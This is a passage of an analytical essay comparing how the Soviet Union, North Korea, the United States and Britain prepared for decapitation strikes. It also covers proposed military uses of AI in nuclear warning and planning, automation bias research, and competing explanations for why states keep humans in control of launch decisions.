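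An officer following such an order would have less freedom than an American commander with delegated authority. In 38 North's view, surviving leaders are not meant to reconsider the plan. Because the officers are people, they could still disobey or fail to act, which is a weakness if the threat is supposed to be certain. If Kim doubted that his order would get through, he might use the weapons while he still could.

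Kim had other options in 2022, but they all required him to trust someone else. He could have named a successor with the power to launch, at the risk of creating a rival. He could have authorized his generals to act if they lost contact with him, but he has replaced his senior military leaders far more often than his father and grandfather did. A prepared order lets him make the decision himself in advance and still applies after his death.

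In 2026 North Korea moved towards delegation, at least on paper. Article 89 of its revised constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* that South Korea disclosed the text in May and North Korea published it in full in November.

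Several news outlets reported that the revised constitution orders an automatic strike if Kim dies. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*, for example, quotes an "Article 3" that nearly matches the wording of the 2022 law, which suggests that reporters had confused the two texts. Despite its headline, Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* distinguishes the two, saying that the law calls for the automatic strike and the constitution allows Kim to delegate.

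Analysts disagree about whether the delegation is new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) says North Korea had never mentioned delegating nuclear command before. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the constitutional article probably just makes public a years-old arrangement, which it traces to the 2022 law. The institute has the better case on the wording, because the 2022 law gave the command organisation only the job of assisting Kim, and 38 North itself had found nothing in that law to suggest passing launch authority to anyone else. But secret plans may well have gone further than the published law.

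Bulin links the amendments to two events in early 2026 that gave Kim new reason to worry: the American capture of Venezuela's president in January, and the killing of Iran's supreme leader, along with about 40 senior military officials, on 28 February. North Korea's parliament met in March, which is consistent with that link. But the published constitution probably combines amendments from several years, and North Korea has not said when it drafted Article 89.

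North Korea also has a practical reason to delegate launch decisions. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) puts its arsenal at about 60 to 100 weapons and describes a growing variety of missiles to carry them. The Institute for the Study of War points out that mobile launchers hiding in remote areas are harder to destroy but easier to cut off from their commanders. Someone closer to the launchers may then need the power to decide whether to fire.

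If Kim does delegate, a person could decide whether to retaliate after his death, and North Korean retaliation would be less automated than the 2022 law implied. Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, reports that Park Won-gon, a professor in Seoul, thinks a nuclear response could still proceed automatically if Kim were unable to decide. Both readings could be true if the command organisation has the authority to decide but also has orders to carry out Kim's plan.

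### How the United States prepared for the same attack

American officials had good reason to fear decapitation as well. Blair describes top-secret studies, since declassified, which all found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill US political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. So a feeling of safety can't explain why the United States did without a dead hand.

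Besides its submarines, the United States relied on airborne command posts. From 1961 to 1990, the Air Force kept one in the air at all times with a general on board. Presidents also told certain officers in advance when they could use nuclear weapons on their own authority. The declassified instructions that Blair describes covered some mid-level generals and admirals as well as the most senior ones.

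The conditions for using this authority were much like Perimeter's. Officers could order retaliation if they had lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair therefore called delegation the American version of the doomsday machine, with less technology and more people who could launch. In 1993, he thought the practice was probably still in effect. Whether it continues today is not publicly known.

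Blair wanted the president to revoke any delegated launch authority. Perimeter depended on the judgment of fewer people than delegation did, but it needed more machinery to work.

Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the American command aircraft used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands, and that the Soviet Union developed a similar but better system in 1977. The claim about the recording may be a misunderstanding, since public accounts of the American system do not mention one. But if Soviet officers believed it, they may have thought they were copying the Americans when they automated the launch order.

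### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain is especially vulnerable to this danger because it is small and keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, one of which is always on patrol. An attack on London could kill everyone able to order retaliation while the weapons at sea survived.

Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The letters stay sealed in safes on board, and a commander would open his only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the government. He would reportedly check, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 was still broadcasting. According to public accounts, the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgment or to place the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

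Like Kim's prepared order, the British prime minister's letter lets a leader's decision take effect after the leader's death. But the prime minister can choose not to retaliate without weakening deterrence, because no enemy knows what the letter contains. A machine could also hold a secret instruction, but Britain doesn't need one because the submarine and its crew are likely to survive and have time to find out what has happened.

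### Comparing the four countries

| Country | Fear of decapitation | Security of the second strike | Degree of automation | Where a person remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | High from the late 1970s | Large forces, but a vulnerable command system and doubts about surviving a first strike | High once the General Staff activates Perimeter: sensors, relay of the order and launch of the missiles | At activation, and probably in the bunker before launch |
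| North Korea | High, and explicit in the 2022 law | Doubtful: a small but growing arsenal on mobile launchers | Probably low: orders prepared in advance | Kim, and the officers who transmit and carry out his orders |
| United States | High, according to its own secret studies | Strong, because of submarines | Low: machines help to warn and communicate | Officers with delegated authority, and launch crews |
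| Britain | High enough to require letters to every submarine | Strong, with one submarine always on patrol | None in the decision | The prime minister in advance, then the submarine's commander and crew |

The security of these four countries' nuclear forces explains the differences between them better than fear of decapitation, which all four prepared for. The United States and Britain could count on their submarines to survive an attack, so they did not need to launch quickly. The Soviet Union and North Korea were less confident that their forces would survive, and they adopted more automatic arrangements. But the Soviet Union also had missile submarines, so it was better able to strike back than a country with only a few exposed missiles would be.

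Leaders' willingness to trust subordinates fits the pattern about as well as the vulnerability of their forces does. American presidents delegated launch authority to generals, and British prime ministers leave the final act, and possibly the decision, to a submarine commander. Soviet leaders and Kim wanted to keep the decision at the top, which made a mechanism or a prepared order more attractive. With only four countries to compare, two of them highly secretive, it is hard to separate the effects of trust and vulnerability.

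The Soviet Union went furthest in automating retaliation, but according to most of the testimony, its sensors could not launch the rockets without an officer. Of these former insiders, only Korobushin described a finished system that needed nobody after activation, and Surikov said Korobushin had advised against such a system.

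## Does the promise cover the uses of AI that militaries want?

The promise mostly doesn't cover them. The uses of AI that interest military officers come before or after the decision to launch, and the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. The 2022 pledge by France, Britain and the United States covers those earlier and later steps, but it requires only that people keep control and stay involved. It sets no limit on how much AI may do in those steps.

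### What Strategic Command wants

US Strategic Command has been open about wanting AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, as Shanahan reports. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, was more emphatic at an intelligence conference in August 2026, saying that the first country to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He wanted AI to give leaders earlier warning and saw a role for it in decision support and wargaming. He also said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, and that the United States was not yet where it needed to be in deploying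 new technology.

Air Force and Space Force officers made similar points at a 2025 symposium. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that they ruled out letting a machine alone decide on nuclear use, but wanted people "in or at least on the loop". A human only on the loop would fall short of the 2022 American commitment.

For now, nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority than other military uses. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon may see little to gain from nuclear AI. It may also be putting other uses first because its officers run conventional operations every week and are not fighting a nuclear war.

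### Six uses and the evidence for them

In 2025, Lin wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that it was not publicly known how any country used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. The evidence has since improved a little for the United States and hardly at all for Russia and China.

Early warning is the best documented use. AI could assess whether an object is a missile, compare a suspected launch's heat with that of earlier launches, and detect faulty sensors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude.

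In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies to propose more ambitious software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence into a single picture of missile and space threats. The software should produce "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds, for an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or "automated workflows", according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The article discusses it mainly as a tool for missile defence. Nuclear warning centres might use it too, since they look for many of the same missiles, but that is a guess.

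Intelligence analysts could use AI to look for preparations for an attack before any missile is launched. Military planners call this stage "left of launch" because it comes before the launch on a timeline. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Rhombus, an AI company, won a $200 million Air Force contract for a strategic decision-making platform. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. That figure means little without knowing what the predictions were about. A program that predicted every day that North Korea would not launch a missile would be right more often, but it would never warn of a launch.

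Rhombus also told Politico that it had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, though it might have looked like it. If true, this is a better argument for the software than its overall accuracy, but the claim comes from the company that sells it.

Shanahan warns that if a state could reliably find its enemies' mobile launchers and submarines, those enemies would doubt their ability to retaliate and have more reason to strike first. Su and colleagues cite a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that described this as a growing worry in both China and Russia. Neither the Lima statement nor the 2022 pledge restricts the use of AI to hunt for another country's weapons.

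Lin suggests that AI could help plan strikes by choosing a cruise missile's flight path long before a war, or by offering commanders options during one. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in its operations in Iran. Correll's interest in decision support makes it plausible that nuclear planners will want the same tools, but this is an inference.

The remaining three uses attract less attention:

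- **Message handling.** The officers at the 2025 symposium thought AI could help launch orders reach their destination quickly and securely. This might mean finding a working radio or satellite link when an enemy jams the others. They were describing a hope rather than a system in service.
- **Cyber defence.** AI would presumably look for intruders in the networks that carry warnings and orders. Scharre and Depp mention this as an area where AI is making progress in American nuclear command.
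- **Maintenance.** AI would predict which parts of a missile or aircraft were about to fail, so that crews could replace them first. Lin cites an AI maintenance program that the US Air Force selected in 2023, but it is unclear whether this covers nuclear missiles.

Russia and China have disclosed much less. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found Russian experts broadly agree that humans should remain central to decisions on nuclear use. Su and colleagues also report that China is thought to be building a layered network of satellites and radars and feeding the data to joint command posts. A retired Chinese rocket-force officer claimed in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. That would require fast analysis, so China has an obvious reason to apply AI to its warning data, but Su and colleagues say nobody has directly linked AI to this effort yet. There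 seems to be no confirmed public example of either country using AI for nuclear strike planning, message handling, cyber defence or maintenance.

### Keeping the final say and still being steered

Lin imagines an entirely automated chain that starts with satellites and radars and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human would still be in the loop, but would know only what the AI had reported about the attack, and so could not tell whether the recommendation was any good.

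Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes this worse. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, suggest several causes. People build a story from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. The first answer they see also influences their later judgments, which tend to stay close to it. And operators will get the blame if they override the machine and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the machine if they follow it.

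*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured automation bias in a simulated flying task. Eighty university students had to keep a target on course while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention and what to do about it. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

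When the aid failed to mention a problem that was visible on the gauges, students using the aid missed the problem about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time.

These students had nothing at stake, so the percentages may not hold for officers in a nuclear crisis. But the students also had the correct information on the screen in front of them, an advantage a president would lack.

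Professional training does not remove the bias either. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is a problem for promises such as China's, that humans must take ultimate responsibility, because making officials responsible for a decision does not by itself make them check the evidence.

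Time pressure makes it harder to check an AI system's recommendations. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call about Lavender, a program that the Israeli military allegedly used to mark people in Gaza as bombing targets. One anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man, although the program reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases. Commanders created that pressure by rewarding officers who approved more targets. In a nuclear attack, the pressure would come from the missile's flight time, which commanders could not extend.

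### A warning with a 96% score

Here is an invented example based on the kind of alert that the Defense Innovation Unit requested. During a crisis, satellites detect what look like missiles rising from the sea near the American coast. They would land in about 15 minutes, and the president would have about 12 minutes to order the launch of America's land-based missiles. In the fifth minute, a radar also detects something. An AI program combines the satellite and radar data with intelligence that enemy submarines have left port, and seconds later it displays an attack warning with 96% confidence. Officers reach the president in the eighth minute, which leaves about four minutes to decide.

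The president asks how sure they are, and they answer "96%". That might mean that 96% of similar alerts in testing were real, or only that the data closely resemble what the program learned to call an attack. Even in the first case, the figure depends on how engineers tested the program. If half of the alarms in their simulations were real attacks, 96% would be much too high for actual use, where the earlier arithmetic suggested that nearly every alarm is false.

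The president then asks for a second opinion. The head of Strategic Command and an intelligence adviser both think it is an attack, but they are looking at the same display, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. The rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack was meant to prevent this. Both kinds did report something, but the program merged their data before anyone saw it. It may have accepted a doubtful radar track because the satellites and the intelligence already pointed to an attack.

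Bad data would make the score even harder to interpret. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants high-confidence notifications even when the data are degraded. If an enemy were jamming the sensors, a leader would especially want a clear number just when the program had the least basis for giving one.

Human warning teams also tell their commanders how confident they are, and they can be wrong too. But a commander can ask an officer where that confidence comes from, and might learn that only one radar has detected the missiles and that their track looks odd. If the program's score cannot be explained, the people on the call may be unable to answer that question in four minutes. The program also cannot account for anything outside its data, such as a reassuring message that the enemy's leader sent an hour ago.

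If the president orders a launch, the United States has still kept its promise in the Lima statement, and it could claim to have also kept the 2022 pledge, since officers passed on the warning. An American president could still decide to wait, because US submarines would survive the attack. A leader without a secure second strike would find it harder to ignore the score. A simple safeguard in either case would be to let the radar crew report to the commander from their own data, without going through the program.

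### The case for using AI anyway

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that faster analysis would leave people more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because a mistake could start a nuclear war, so people would have to check every alert. If the software saved two minutes and the check took three, the leader would have one minute less than before.

That objection is valid for alerts that officers would not otherwise have had to check. But people already have to check today's warnings, and software might help them. The argument that AI saves time is stronger when the AI looks for faults than when it confirms attacks. A program that detects a broken sensor could quickly end a false alarm, and if it wrongly reported a fault during a real attack, the usual result would be a delay. A country whose submarines will survive can still retaliate after a delay, but one that fears losing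 its weapons in a first strike may not be able to, and would worry more about a program that missed an attack.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, agrees that a computer must not decide on nuclear use. But he thinks the Pentagon should use AI, including language models, to predict how an enemy would react. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might predict a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

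Peters concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's behaviour better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But it would be very hard to find out whether it can, because China has never faced an attack like this and so there is no record to test the forecast against. If the true chance of a nuclear response were 30%, a forecast of 12% would look as precise as a correct one. Human advisers lack that record too, and building a model might at least make planners write down their assumptions. But a general knows that an adviser's hunch is a guess, and may forget this when a computer gives the same guess as a percentage.

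Lin is more selective, arguing that an AI application is less risky the more fully it meets six conditions. The table rates three of the uses above against these conditions. The ratings follow Lin's reasoning, but he does not rate the uses individually.

| Lin's condition | Predicting part failures | Planning a strike in peacetime | Assessing an attack warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
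| Companies are developing something similar | Yes | Partly, for choosing routes | Partly, for combining sensor data |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | A few minutes at most |
| People can compare the output with known facts | Yes | Partly | For test launches, but not for real attacks |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | Yes | Only if officers can still see the separate sensor reports |
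| People can prevent the worst consequences of a failure | Yes | Yes, by reviewing the plan | Only before the missiles launch |

Maintenance meets all six conditions, but assessing an attack warning meets hardly any of them fully. Peters's forecasts would also do badly, because Lin thinks AI is poorly suited to judging an enemy's intentions. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control in some places. It could flag signs of trouble, such as money or drug problems, among people with access to nuclear weapons, or help guards confirm people's identities from the way they walk.

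### Shanahan's middle position

Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, does not want to halt the adoption of AI. He expects it to be very valuable, with minimal risk, in warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research. But he considers today's language models too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that inform nuclear options.

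Shanahan also worries about how the risks of different systems combine, which is easy to miss when one judges each application separately, as Lin does. Suppose a language model summarises intercepted messages for a report on conventional forces. An analyst quotes the summary in a second report, and a warning program treats that report as evidence of an attack. Each use might look harmless, and by the time the result reached the president, perhaps nobody would know that a language model had been involved. Shanahan therefore wants militaries to trace how all their systems, including conventional ones, could influence a nuclear decision. He would accept prohibitions where the combined risk is too high.

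An enemy could use the same route to plant false information. Shanahan gives the example of a faked recording of a leader's statement in a crisis. Correll has warned that countries are experimenting with deepfakes and AI influence campaigns to affect government decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, Stratcom chief says* (2026). Keeping AI out of a country's own command system would not protect its leaders from these tactics.

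Disclosure would help most in a crisis that lasted days or weeks, when advisers could check the original evidence. A president with four minutes to decide could do little with the knowledge that AI had helped prepare the warning. Shanahan recognises this problem, so he wants governments to study these risks now and rehearse them in exercises, though he doubts any exercise can reproduce a real crisis.

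Peters, Lin and Shanahan disagree about how much AI should do, but all three would leave the launch decision to people. Biden and Xi declared restraint on that same decision, where AI seems to offer militaries the least. Militaries expect AI to be more useful for producing the warnings, forecasts and options that reach a leader, and the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on any specific limits on those uses.

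## Does low utility explain the restraint better than its rivals?

Low utility best explains why some states have partly automated nuclear retaliation and others have not. It explains less well why governments have promised human control. They made that promise in wording that required them to give up little and rejected wording that would have required them to give up more, and they might have done so whatever their reason for leaving launches to people.

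### Five explanations

The simplest explanation for the restraint is that automation offers most nuclear-armed states very little and risks starting a war by mistake. If this is right, we would expect states to automate most where their forces or leaders are most vulnerable, and to become more interested in automation as they become more vulnerable.

Officials might instead find it morally abhorrent to let a machine decide to kill millions of people. If so, they would refuse even when automation would help them. A government that automated the decision anyway would expect condemnation and try to hide or excuse what it had done.

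Another possible explanation is that leaders are unwilling to give up power over the gravest decision they could face. If so, we would expect them to keep that decision from generals as well as from machines. But it is unclear what they would want after their deaths, when someone or something else has to act, and a leader who distrusts his generals may prefer that a machine do so.

Governments may instead be holding back because they don't trust the technology yet. If so, we would expect militaries to use AI first where mistakes do little harm, and their restraint to weaken as the technology improves.

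The least flattering explanation is that the promise shows no restraint, because governments are only promising to do what they would have done anyway. If so, we would expect them to make the promise readily, prefer loose wording and resist anything that outsiders could check.

| Explanation | Which states should automate launch | What would end the restraint | Attitude to stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
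| Automation offers little | Those with vulnerable forces or leaders | Doubts about surviving a first strike | Little objection to the principle |
| It is morally abhorrent | None, even when it would help | A change in moral attitudes | Support |
| Leaders will not give up the decision | Few, perhaps those whose leaders distrust their officers | A leader who trusts a machine more than a successor | Acceptance of the principle, but dislike of outside control |
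| The technology is not yet trusted | Those most confident in their machines | Better AI, or too much confidence in it | Support for temporary limits |
| The promise costs nothing | No prediction | No prediction | Opposition to any rule with a cost |

These explanations overlap. An unreliable launch system has little military utility, so distrust of the technology is partly a form of low utility. Better AI would distinguish the two, because it would remove the distrust without giving a state with secure submarines much more reason to launch quickly. A state would give up little by making the promise if automation had low utility, but the same would be true if its leader were attached to power. Declining to automate also counts as restraint only if automation has some use.

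### Military value and perceived horror

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States are more likely to want a limit when a weapon has little military value and when they see it as horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills indiscriminately, or threatens the political order or stability between rivals.

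Military value matters most in their account. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones but far more useful, and the states that have them have kept them. A weapon's value also depends on its owner's situation. Japan largely gave up firearms for about 250 years after 1600, when it had almost no enemies to use them against. It still had coastal cannons more than 200 years old when American warships arrived in 1853, and it then rearmed within decades.

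Whether a limit can work depends on four further conditions. The line between permitted and forbidden conduct must be clear, states must be able to comply in practice, they need some way to see whether others comply, and few states should need to agree.

Automatic launch does well on the first half of this test. Most nuclear-armed states would gain little from it, and an accidental nuclear war would be about as horrible as anything could be. It does worse on the second half. Biden and Xi spoke for only two of the nine states that have nuclear weapons. Governments have not defined "human control over the decision", so the rule is less simple than "no gas", which Thomas Schelling thought the enemies in the Second World War could follow because it allowed no exceptions. Scharre and Lamberth also point out that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command, and that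 a state could change its software after inspectors left.

One rival explanation is that states keep to limits mainly because they fear an enemy will respond in kind. Germany, for instance, did not use gas in the Second World War against powers that could have gassed its own people. This fear is a much weaker reason not to automate nuclear launch. If Russia automated its retaliation, the United States could not punish it by doing the same, since that would only increase the danger to both. Low military value must therefore explain more of the restraint here than it did with gas.

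Their idea of horror is also broader than stigma. A general who rejects automatic launch because it might start a war by accident is making a military judgment and need not feel moral revulsion. Their framework can therefore explain why states would welcome a limit on automatic launch without showing that anyone finds such launches abhorrent.

### Taboos and the reply that the weapons were not very useful

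Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, made the best-known argument for the power of stigma in a 1999 article, *The Nuclear Taboo*. She called deterrence, the usual explanation for why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, "either wrong or incomplete". Deterrence does not explain, for example, why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraq, which had none to retaliate with.

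Tannenwald thinks a taboo has developed, which she defined for SGI Quarterly as "a normative prohibition on the use of nuclear weapons". Such a taboo gives the government another drawback to weigh, and it also shapes what officials think a civilised country does, so that some options never come up for discussion.

Richard Price, another political scientist, similarly argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither the limited usefulness of chemical weapons nor the fear of retaliation fully explains why states have mostly not used them. He traced the prohibition to its particular history, including the ban on gas shells at the 1899 Hague conference and the idea that civilised states do not fight with gas.

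A sceptic can reply that states seldom had much reason to use nuclear weapons. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Cold War leaders never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike, because it would have brought nuclear retaliation. It accepts that a taboo exists but warns that a government could break it.

The history of gas gives this reply some support. States had agreed to restrict gas before both world wars. They still fired 66 million gas shells in the First World War, but gas caused less than 1% of the deaths and had little effect on the outcome. By the Second World War, governments knew this. Scharre and Lamberth note that the British planned to use explosive bombs rather than gas on the beaches if Germany invaded, because they thought explosives would work better. They meant to save gas for enemy-occupied ports, where dockworkers would have no protection.

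The comparison does not fully separate usefulness from stigma, though, because gas proved indecisive and became notorious in the same war. Gas also has some military value, since it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Scharre and Lamberth observe that far more states would use it if military value were all that mattered.

Low utility can also create a taboo. After the great powers fought a total war without using gas on each other's armies, people became more inclined to think that civilised countries didn't use it. The same could happen with automatic launch. Governments might avoid it at first because it offers them little, and their successors might come to regard it as unthinkable.

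Pentagon officials were puzzled in 2021 when Chris McGuire proposed the American promise, and this possibility makes their reaction hard to interpret. They may have seen no military use for automatic launch, but people also react that way when a taboo is so strong that nobody considers breaking it.

### What the evidence favours

As the low-utility explanation predicts, the Soviet Union and North Korea, which doubted that their forces would survive an attack, adopted more automatic arrangements for retaliation than the United States and Britain, which had secure submarines. The Soviet case is also evidence against a strong moral prohibition, since Perimeter, once switched on, automated nearly every step except, probably, the last.

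*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* extends the same reasoning to AI. It predicts that states more confident in their second strike are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might therefore find automation more tempting than the United States does. This is still a forecast, because there is very little evidence about how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems.

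The idea that leaders won't share this power fits the history less well. President Eisenhower let commanders use nuclear weapons in urgent situations when they could not reach him, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* recounts. A president might still trust a general with a decision he would never give to a computer. But the same wish for control that could have kept machines out of the American system could also have led Soviet leaders, who trusted their officers less, to bring machines into theirs.

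Russia is another case that fits this explanation poorly. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an underwater drone, later named Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon without a crew. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that most states will avoid such weapons because they want full control over anything that can cause mass destruction, but calls Russia "a large caveat". A drone without a crew need not decide for itself when to attack, but Russia seems willing to accept less control over a weapon to improve its chance of reaching the target.

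Even in the Soviet Union, the military apparently kept an officer in the bunker and rejected a fully automatic trigger. This hardly separates the explanations, because no public evidence shows why:

- **Low utility:** removing the last few officers would have gained the military little and taken away a safeguard.
- **Distrust of the technology:** nobody had tested the sensors in a nuclear war.
- **Moral abhorrence:** the marshals may have found the idea monstrous.
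- **Leaders' wish for control:** they may have preferred an officer who was at least supposed to obey them.

Militaries have continued to adopt AI for warning, analysis and planning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which was for nuclear decisions. The commentary argues that armed forces want AI mainly to find and hit moving targets repeatedly, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. This fits the low-utility explanation well. However, the Chinese military might not advertise a secret nuclear project, so the absence of such requests is weaker evidence than the study's size suggests.

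This spread of AI counts against a general stigma on using it near nuclear weapons, but is compatible with a narrower stigma on letting a machine make the launch decision. It is also hard to square with the idea that militaries are holding back because they distrust the technology. Distrust should make them especially reluctant to use AI in attack warning, where a mistake could mislead a president, but the public evidence of AI use is strongest there. Distrust may instead explain why they still want people to check the warnings.

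Distrust is also a poor guarantee of restraint, because it can disappear before the technology deserves trust. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes three stages that new technologies often go through. People first expect too much of a technology, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn what it can do. A military in the first stage might automate a dangerous task too early, while one in the second might reject software that could have caught a false alarm.

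The cheap-promise explanation best fits the UN resolution of December 2025, which no nuclear-armed state supported. Low utility alone would not predict this lack of support, because a state with no use for automatic launch loses nothing by renouncing it, though it might still object to explaining its command system to outsiders. Moral abhorrence fits the vote worst, since a government that found automatic launch monstrous would presumably want to condemn it. But the vote is only weak evidence about the principle of human control, because governments never voted on that principle separately.

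If low utility explained the promises of human control, the states with the most secure forces should have promised the most. The United States, Britain and France, which all have nuclear weapons on submarines, did make the broadest pledge in 2022. Russia's wording is vaguer, and North Korea has promised nothing. Pakistan is an exception, because it endorsed the broad wording at the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI even though it has more reason than most to keep its options open. The alliance between the United States, Britain and France could also explain the pattern, since they wrote their pledge together.

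China's long reluctance to make the promise suggests that it had something to lose by making it. But if it lost only some secrecy, the promise could still have little effect on what its military can do.

The answer depends largely on whether the Soviet Union had a fully automatic launch system in place, as General Korobushin claimed. If it did, the case for low utility would be stronger, because the state that automated would be the one with the most to gain from it. Explanations based on moral abhorrence, leaders' wish for control and distrust of the technology would all look weaker, since none of these would have prevented automation.

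### Easy, symbolic or a real achievement?

AI Frontiers argues that the Lima statement was easy to make because Biden and Xi ruled out something "they would never have considered anyway". It attributes this more to politicians' self-confidence than to military value. It argues that elected leaders would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war, and that voters would punish any leader who proposed it. Authoritarian leaders, it says, are even less willing to hand over important decisions. It favours dropping "purely symbolic measures" and limiting weapons that leave leaders less time to decide, such as hypersonic missiles.

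"Never" is too strong a claim about leaders in general. Soviet officials considered a fully automatic trigger, and some reportedly approved it before the military turned it down. Outsiders cannot confirm the commentary's claim that only Xi has the authority to launch China's nuclear weapons.

Pranay Vaddi, the former Biden official, considers the shared sentence a win but not an agreement. He told ChinaTalk that much of the discussion outside government is now about how to turn it into "something real". That would require each country to understand how the other is bringing AI into its armed forces, and both keep that secret.

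Others see more in the statement. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Sofia Guerra (2024), who lobbies Congress for the advocacy group Win Without War, calls the emphasis on human control a "modest but significant entry point" to wider arms control talks. Guerra also acknowledges that Beijing's preconditions, including American concessions on Taiwan, had stalled progress. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats the statement as evidence that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

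None of these more favourable accounts claims that the Lima statement stopped a plan to automate a launch. They disagree with the sceptics mainly about whether a promise that changed nothing at first can have an effect later. Guerra's answer depends on further talks, and the two governments have held no formal talks on nuclear arms control since the statement.

### Balloons, the seabed and biological weapons

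States have agreed before to limit weapons they had little use for at the time. In 1899 at The Hague, governments banned dropping projectiles from balloons. They were unsure what the new aircraft could do, and they worried that armies would fly over the front and bomb undefended cities. They limited the ban to five years, which suggests they did not want to give up a new weapon permanently before they knew its value. By the time they renewed the ban in 1907, aeroplanes had been flying for four years.

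The ban lost support as aircraft improved. A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, missed its target and killed nine civilians. Germany later carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain. Scharre and Lamberth write that these raids killed about 1,400 people and did little damage.

So restraint collapsed well before bombing had proved decisive, because governments only had to believe that it might be. Between the wars, the head of Britain's Royal Air Force claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times greater than its physical effect. In the Second World War, bombing destroyed large parts of more than 20 German cities, yet civilian morale did not collapse. Likewise, the low utility of automatic launch protects the promise only as long as leaders believe that its utility is low. An exaggerated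 view of what AI can do might be enough to change their minds.

Limits on bombing failed partly because aircraft were valuable, but the form of the limits also mattered. Later rules allowed attacks on military targets but not on civilians nearby, and in August 1940 lost German crews bombed central London by mistake, which set off reprisals against cities on both sides. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually last longer than rules that permit some uses of a weapon and forbid others. The Lima statement resembles the weaker kind of rule, because a state may use AI for everything around the launch decision as long as AI does not make the decision.

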